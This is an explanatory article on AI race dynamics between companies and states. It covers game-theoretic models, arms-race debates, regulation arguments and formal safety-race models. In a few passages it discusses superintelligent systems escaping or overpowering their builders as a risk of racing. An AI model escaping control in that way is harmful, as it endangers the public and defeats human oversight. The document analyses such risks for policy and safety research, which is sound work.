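# AI race dynamics and whether safety measures can slow a race to deploy

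## What a race to deploy is and what slowing it would mean

An AI race is a competition among companies, states or both to build and use more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main rivalries are among American AI companies and between the United States and China. In a race to deploy, each actor gains by releasing or using a system before the others, even if that means testing it less. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, describes how a company that holds back a model for more tests risks losing market share to a less careful competitor, and how a country that imposes safety measures may fear that others will not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats such pressure as an amplifier of other dangers, because releasing systems without adequate testing makes both misuse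 and loss of control more likely.

### Three competitions with one name

Companies compete for customers and investment. According to *AI and Arms Races*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, the leading firms are not building weapons, and the most reliable measures of their success are revenue and market share. A lead in this market tends to be short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that OpenAI had said little about its methods, but the release alone proved to competitors that the approach worked.

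States compete for military advantage. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", according to the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. Arbel and Tokson quote his view that "speed wins" in military AI, and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment between AI systems and their users. An arms race usually means a competition in which states build up military capability in response to each other. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter test, which Scharre (2021) applies to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Under this test, the military spending of two or more nations must grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race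 at more than 10 percent, possibly as high as 25 percent. Scholars dispute whether AI competition meets such a test.

Companies and states also compete to build AI that automates AI research. If each system speeds up work on its successor, a small lead might grow into a very large one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that this possibility alone could set off intense rivalry, since some people believe that the first country to get there could dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor races to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental work) if its decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to get there sooner than others. Such an actor will avoid rules that slow its own work and will try to slow everyone else's.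 Arbel and Tokson doubt that getting there first would bring so large an advantage, because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up.

In the competition to automate research, unlike the other two, a company can put a model to work on its own research long before any customer sees it, so a check made only before public release comes too late. One model may also serve all three purposes, since a system that writes software for paying customers can look for flaws in an enemy's networks and write code for training the next model.

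Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China, including one to spread AI through the economy and one to supply other countries with chips and data centres. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they list as one to avoid.

### Who takes part

The American frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which publish many of their models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Third-party evaluators such as METR, a research organisation in California, test models or review the companies' safety claims. Some governments have their own testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security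 Institute. Defence ministries buy or commission AI systems and decide when soldiers may rely on them, so the ministries are customers of the developers and also compete with one another.

### Why rivals may hurry when none of them wants to

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two parties can each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later explained it with a story about two prisoners. The table below replaces the prisoners with two AI developers and uses the standard points from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. The first number in each cell is developer A's points, and the second is developer B's.

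| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases early | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 5 points by releasing early and only 3 by testing. If B releases early, A gets 1 point by also releasing early and 0 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had tested fully. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own, but which need not be good for any of them.

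A shared danger can change the game. Suppose any early release, by one developer or by both, has an even chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Releasing early against a rival that tests then yields an expected 2.5 points instead of 5. That is less than the 3 for testing, so full testing by both becomes an equilibrium. But early release by both remains an equilibrium, since it yields half a point on average and testing alone yields zero. Each developer would now test if it trusted the other to test. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a much fuller model of two firms. At intermediate levels of danger, racing (developing capabilities as fast as one can) and pacing (holding their growth to a rate that safety work can match) are both equilibria, and a firm that slows down alone may merely give up its lead.

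Between states, this kind of mistrust produces a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* made the idea central to the study of international relations. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible basic goals can still end up in competition and at war. Scharre gives the example of chemical weapons in the First World War. Fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own programme, and the result was more suffering on both sides with no great military advantage to either. Such fears may be harder to settle with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and estimates of what it can do are often wrong.

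### Hazard and externality

In the altered game, the even chance of disaster arose only once. Real danger would build up over time, so it is better measured by the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard *h*, the chance of disaster within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*). A hazard of 4 percent a year gives a chance of about 18 percent over five years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the most capable AI exceeds a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions.

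An externality is a harm that one party's choice causes to others, so that party has little reason to count it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without consent. The victims bear the harm, which is not included in the product's price. A hazard externality is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, which gives each firm some reason to be careful. But each firm considers only its own lost profits, not its rival's or the harm to the public. If firms also counted those losses, they would find pacing easier to sustain.

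### Three families of mitigation

A measure can slow a race by changing what the winner gains, the drawbacks of moving fast, or what rivals know about each other. Jervis drew a similar list from the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is more likely when exploiting the other side brings little gain, when mutual hostility does both sides great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Most proposals for AI fall under access control, evaluation or governance.

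Access control limits who may use a model, hold its weights or buy the chips needed to build one. Export controls on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese developers to move quickly, and Kahl and Mitre credit them with part of the American lead. Other limits make it harder for rivals to copy the leader's gains through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran over 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Access control could slow the race or speed it up. A leader that feels secure can test for longer, but developers also have more reason to rush for a lead that rivals cannot copy.

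Evaluation includes reviews by outsiders and pre-deployment testing, which checks a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before release. Testing takes time, so on its own it increases the disadvantage of being cautious. It could help slow a race by giving rivals information about one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, mainly to verify that companies keep their promises. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a stake in the matter, but Fudenberg and Koh reach a compatible theoretical result, that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built.

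Governance means laws, shared standards and agreements, including the limits on speed that several company heads called for in 2026. Its particular strength is that a common rule binds every competitor at once. If each early release in the table above carried a 3-point fine, releasing early would bring 2 points against a careful rival and −2 against a hasty one. Full testing would be the better choice in both cases, so both developers would test. If only A faced the fine, A would test and B would release early, leaving A with 0 points and B with 5. The fine also works only if somebody can detect an early release, so governance usually depends on evaluation.

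### Four meanings of slowing

People who talk about slowing a race may want slower growth in capabilities, more time between training a model and releasing it, more safety work however fast capabilities grow, or a smaller chance of disaster. A measure can achieve one of these without achieving the others.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls the delay very substantial in a field where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it seems to slow capabilities only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it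 postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps a little more, because the company's other research goes on. Amodei said the delay was meant to gain time to improve security and alignment, and the forecast does not measure progress on either.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. A 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures are the middle of wide ranges and come from a forecasting model rather than from experience.

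A longer delay before public release gives testers more time, but it can also hide progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm's new capabilities stay invisible until deployment, a longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes breaking a shared restraint more tempting. Adding time for testing could therefore speed up development, unless outsiders can see what the firm is developing.

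Slower growth also does not reduce the chance of disaster by itself. At the hazard of 4 percent a year used above, if capabilities take ten years to pass through a dangerous range instead of five, the chance of disaster rises from 18 to about 33 percent. The delay reduces that chance only if the yearly hazard falls by more than half, which depends on what people do with the time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause leaves existing systems as dangerous as they were until safety work catches up. The hazard in their model also depends only on the most capable system, so a trailing firm could stop altogether without making anyone safer at that moment.

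### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the only stable outcome in their game when the hazard is low enough, but nobody has measured the real hazard, so we don't know whether it is low enough for their result to apply. Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. In early 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An experimenter can change one condition and watch the effect, though the stakes are small and the players seldom run companies or armies.

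Field observation draws on real actors' release dates, test reports and budgets, but it cannot show how long a company would have tested a model without rivals. Companies also choose much of what they disclose, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well current safety practices work, partly because few incidents become public. Completed historical cases with high stakes, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, can show that rivalry has driven two states into a costly build-up. Because each navy could count the other's ships, that race is a weaker guide to how fast an AI race would run.

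## Arguments over whether AI competition is an arms race

American policy already treats AI competition as a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and, as Arbel and Tokson note, made dominance in that race its main goal. A commission that advises Congress on China had asked in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Chinese leaders use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

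These statements show that powerful people believe in a race, or find it useful to say so, but not that going fast would serve them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, gives the example of chess champions who play fiercely at an event where every prize is for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify putting others at great risk and to dismiss coordination with rivals as hopeless. Both arguments require that going fast actually be in a racer's interest.

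### The case for a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and full case in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To illustrate the military value of a technological lead, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition about 20 to 30 years ahead in technology defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

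Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles before launch. If AI systems improved their successors quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes as enough superiority to dominate the whole world.

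He also expects no treaty to hold. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a side that cheats could gain everything, and each side has to fear that the other will. Checking on each other would help, but rivals disagree even about how to measure AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to be too large to hide. It would show in electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

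Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that moving fast can improve safety. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still be ahead, but with only a two-month lead it could not stop at all without risking that lead. He therefore wants the democracies to build a wide lead, use part of it for safety work, and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts common limits.

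This plan needs a lead that rivals cannot steal. Aschenbrenner wrote that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could take their key algorithms almost trivially, and he urged the government to lock the laboratories down. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response he expected. Someone who doubts his political forecasts can still believe there is a race. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, describes the contest as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else.

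### Doubts about the prize

Arbel and Tokson's first objection is that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which a country could win by being first to put a person on the Moon. A military lead in AI would have to be defended year after year, and could be made permanent only by conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. They doubt that the officials who talk of winning have any of this in mind. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the same point in *Winning Arms Races*, arguing that it is hard to say what winning would achieve without a plan for using the lead. If the United States reached AGI a year before China, it could hack or bomb Chinese laboratories, buy China off, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up.

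Their second objection is that knowledge spreads between companies. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on factories and skills learned through practice, while AI methods spread through papers and researchers who change companies.

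This is a good argument against a lasting lead but a weaker one against Aschenbrenner, whose case requires only a short, decisive lead. Little happened in the four months between o1 and R1 that OpenAI could have used to shut DeepSeek out, but the case for a race is about a later period, when AI does most of the research. Arbel and Tokson expect that rivals would soon catch up even then, but that is also a forecast. Although both sides agree that rivals will catch up eventually, they disagree about what a leader could do before that happens.

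Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and say that this makes racing more dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat any military, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of the system would be as dangerous as losing a war, since it could by assumption overpower the country that built it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy, which the race was supposed to protect. A country would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from winning.

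Grace compares AI competition to a "Trojan horse race". Several cities are each dragging a huge wooden horse through their own gates, determined to get the treasure inside it before their enemies get theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are bringing in horses is not, by itself, a reason for a city to want the biggest one.

Scharre objects to the word "arms". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which had military uses but larger effects across the whole economy. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent. Military power followed economic growth. By this reasoning, a country gains more from using AI widely than from getting the best model first. Scharre also argues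 that military spending on AI is too small for an arms race. He cites an estimate that American defence research on AI came to $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent.

Scharre is right that "arms race" describes AI competition poorly, but the competition can still be dangerous. Most AI spending is private, and a data centre built for office software could also serve an army, so a worried rival will look beyond the defence budget. Scharre also thinks that AI competition creates a security dilemma and could lead militaries to skip tests.

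### When speed is the best reply

A simple game can show what these disagreements are about. Two developers compete, and the winner gets 100 points while the runner-up gets fewer. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If only one hurries, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 20 percent chance of happening and leaves both with nothing. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. The table shows one developer's expected points for three values of second place. The numbers are illustrative.

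| This developer, its rival | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 70 | Second place worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 60 | 85 | 95 |
| Hurried, careful | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Careful, hurried | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| Hurried, hurried | 42 | 59.5 | 66.5 |

When second place is worth 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, but when both hurry, both end up with 42 points instead of 60. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly describes the AI race as something that may serve each participant in the short term but leaves humanity worse off.

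When second place is worth 70, a developer does better by hurrying only if its rival hurries too. If the rival is careful, being careful is worth 85 and hurrying is worth 80. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma and believe it fits superintelligence. When second place is worth 90, hurrying is a mistake whatever the rival does.

The danger is the same in all three columns and only the runner-up's share changes, which is why it matters so much whether knowledge leaks. Suppose the winner gets *W*, the runner-up gets *L*, and the chance of disaster is *p* if one developer hurries and *q* if both do. A developer does best to hurry against a careful rival when *W*(1 − *p*) is greater than (*W* + *L*)/2, and against a hurried rival when (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2 is greater than *L*(1 − *p*).

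Greater danger, by contrast, can remove the reason to hurry against a careful rival but still leave hurrying as the best response to a hurried one, as the earlier game with an even chance of disaster showed. This is because a careful developer is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival. If second place is worth 20 and one hurried developer brings a 50 percent chance of disaster, being careful is the best response to a hurried rival only if a second hurried developer would raise that chance above 83 percent.

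This exposes a weakness in the Trojan horse comparison. Soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse are mainly the neighbour's problem, whereas an AI system that escapes control in one country could harm every other country. Grace's argument therefore gives rivals a strong reason to stop together, but gives any one of them less reason to stop alone. *Against racing to AGI* responds to a similar objection, that if the opponent is racing anyway, most of the danger already exists and it makes sense to try to win. It answers that no rival is certain to race, and that starting a race may be what persuades the other side to join. It takes no position on what to do if a rival were certain to race.

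Much also depends on how bad a government thinks losing the race would be compared with a disaster. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology if America does not. If that government regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction, it goes ahead. In the game above, it would value second place at zero, so haste would be its best choice against a careful rival at any chance of disaster below 50 percent. Somebody who thinks life under a rival's dominance would be bad but survivable will accept only a lower chance of disaster.

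Which column is right depends on how quickly rivals can copy an advance, what the leader can do before they copy it, how dangerous a hurried system is, and how much a second one adds to the danger. It also depends on whether haste reliably wins, which Arbel and Tokson doubt. The best data concern copying. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, which suggests that second place is quite valuable in the ordinary market for AI. But it is weak evidence about a system that can improve itself, and nobody has a reliable figure for the danger.

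### The missile gap and the effect of race talk

A developer's best choice is the same whatever it believes about its rival when second place is worth 20 or 90, but depends on that belief when second place is worth 70. In that case, the developer should hurry if it thinks the chance that its rival is hurrying is above about 59 percent, and otherwise take care. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can therefore end up racing because one misjudged the other.

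The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. After the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, American officials feared that they were falling behind in long-range missiles, and some forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts added to the fear, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had few missiles. In September 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The American build-up continued anyway and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

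Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* compares the fear of losing to China in AI with this episode, and some evidence supports the comparison. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* points to modest government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries and the many models developers give away, none of which would be likely in an all-out race. It also cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment.

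But the comparison fails in several places. Photographs could settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they can't show how capable an AI model is or what its developer will do with it. The missile estimate also concerned weapons that a rival had or would soon have, while the argument over China is largely about what its leaders will decide later. Aschenbrenner concedes that China was not making an all-out effort in 2024 but expects that to change once its leaders see what AGI would mean, so low estimates of China's present effort would not prove him wrong. AI also differs from missiles in that its methods leak and more capable systems could escape their owners' control. Finally, the missile gap would have stopped mattering if the Soviet threat had proved imaginary, but American AI companies would still be competing with each other if China dropped out.

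In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, because much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead and governments may miscalculate. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster. The missile gap lends Kreps's argument little support, since better information ended that scare, rather than faster building.

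Talk that spreads a mistaken belief in an AI race could start a real one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. They warn that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and they look for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Arbel and Tokson think race talk can set off a security dilemma, in which people take each round of investment as evidence that the race was real. *Against Aschenbrenner* accuses *Situational Awareness* of helping to create the dangerous world it predicts. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors to a 2026 Cambridge essay collection think the race story is powerful more because it can bring about what it describes than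 because it is accurate.

Nobody has measured how large the effect is. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT, people in American policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate, and how these ideas became a strategy of keeping China from getting there first. This is decent evidence that ideas shaped American policy. It is much harder to establish whether American talk has changed Chinese policy, because Chinese leaders also respond to things like export controls and might have invested heavily anyway. If coming second really is worth very little, careful language will not stop anybody from racing.

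### Whether regulation hands victory to a rival

In domestic politics, people mostly invoke the race to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. Vice President Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Companies that would have to obey the rules make similar arguments. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the government that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security, and its proposal for a voluntary partnership. He sees a milder version of this in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

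Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: a lead will last, rules seriously slow innovation, and speed adds more to national security than oversight does. He rejects all three, arguing that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese systems is evidence against a lasting lead. Clear rules can help companies by reducing legal uncertainty. And a country that gives up oversight makes it easier for everyone, including its enemies, to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

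Abiri's first reply can also be used against regulation. If a lead lasts only a few months, a rule that causes a few months' delay could eliminate it. Abiri can answer that such a short lead was never worth much, but Aschenbrenner denies this. The other way to defend regulation is to show that it causes very little delay or expense.

Scott Alexander's late 2025 blog essay in Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates how much safety regulation would reduce the American lead. Under the main American safety bills of that year, the largest developers would publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and report the results. Alexander guesses that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the at least $25 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told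 him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost to about 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. By his estimate, the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and after these costs it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China could.

He compares this with the sale of chips. He cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China. Some people who say safety rules would lose the race also support those sales. Alexander thinks a different kind of regulation could slow America down. Colorado's AI law of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and employers that use AI for decisions to carry out yearly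 assessments and hear appeals, which might discourage small organisations from using AI at all. He believes that China hopes to win by using slightly weaker models more widely, and that rules on users would therefore do more harm than rules on a few rich developers.

Some safety rules might even help the country that adopts them. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection against theft would preserve the kind of lead Aschenbrenner wants.

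Alexander's figures are rough guesses, and they measure delay mostly as an expense. A company can pay for more testing, but spending more would not shorten a compulsory waiting period. He equates the American advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. A rule that delayed every American model by three months, and no Chinese ones, would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

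## Models in which rivals choose their level of safety once

In the games described so far, a developer can choose only to be careful or to rush. A real developer decides how much safety to give up, and its choice depends on its own ability, what it knows about its rivals and how much it would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a short model that includes all three factors. Researchers have since built many models that extend or challenge it.

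### A race with one winner

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams do no damage, whatever safety levels they chose.

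A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Second place in the earlier game, worth 70 points out of 100, corresponds to an enmity of 0.3.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If the strongest possible team stays careful, the weakest can beat it by taking enough risk when *μ* is 0.5, but not when *μ* is 5.

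Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing a level just below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, this leader could be completely safe, and with no lead it would take no precautions.

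Teams may know less than this. If each of *n* teams knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose *μ*/(*en*). Both safety levels are capped at 1. To derive the second formula, suppose a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the cut makes its AI more likely to fail in those races, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

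The table applies the formulas to five cases and gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams, enmity and *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
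| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The chance of disaster falls when enmity is lower or capability matters more, and it usually rises with the number of teams. But more teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

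The model is best known for its result about information. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. In the third row, however, two teams that already know their own capability become safer when they learn each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that the danger grows with what teams know about each other, although their discussion admits this exception when enmity and *μ* are both low.

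### Luck and openness

In that model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker of two states a chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 20.

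More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since rivals have little reason to give up safety for a lead that may not count. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states learn each other's capability, those far apart ease off, while those close together cut their precautions. In one set of simulations with an enmity of 0.9, openness made races more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) was above 6 and safer when it was below.

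Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American missile build-up by showing credibly how few missiles it had. Sputnik had the opposite effect, because it revealed a rival that was only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases do not test the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it. The model still implies that publishing what AI systems can do is safer early on, when nobody knows which line of research will succeed, than near the end of a close race. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

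They also drop the assumption that losers are harmless. If both states' precautions matter equally, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capability, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless that level is already at its maximum). This is another example of the hazard externality, and it suggests that the original model understates the danger from AI, because a trailing company's system could also do serious harm.

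### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology or wait, and how powerful a version to use. The more a state knows, the more safely it can use any given version. The states choose more than once, but each bases its choice only on how much both sides know at the time, so neither can punish the other for past recklessness.

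The paper finds that making a technology safer can raise the total chance of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. If using the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster each time, both states use it at every stage. Above about 20 percent, both hold back while one is behind, and if it catches up, both use a weaker and safer version. Safety research that lowered the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the total risk, because both states would stop holding back. Below 17 percent, further improvements help, since both states already use the most powerful version whenever they can. Improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals will accept large risks anyway.

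This is a reason to be careful about making weapons slightly safer when states have so far refused to use them. It applies less to AI companies that already release their best models, because making those models safer cannot lead the companies to start releasing them.

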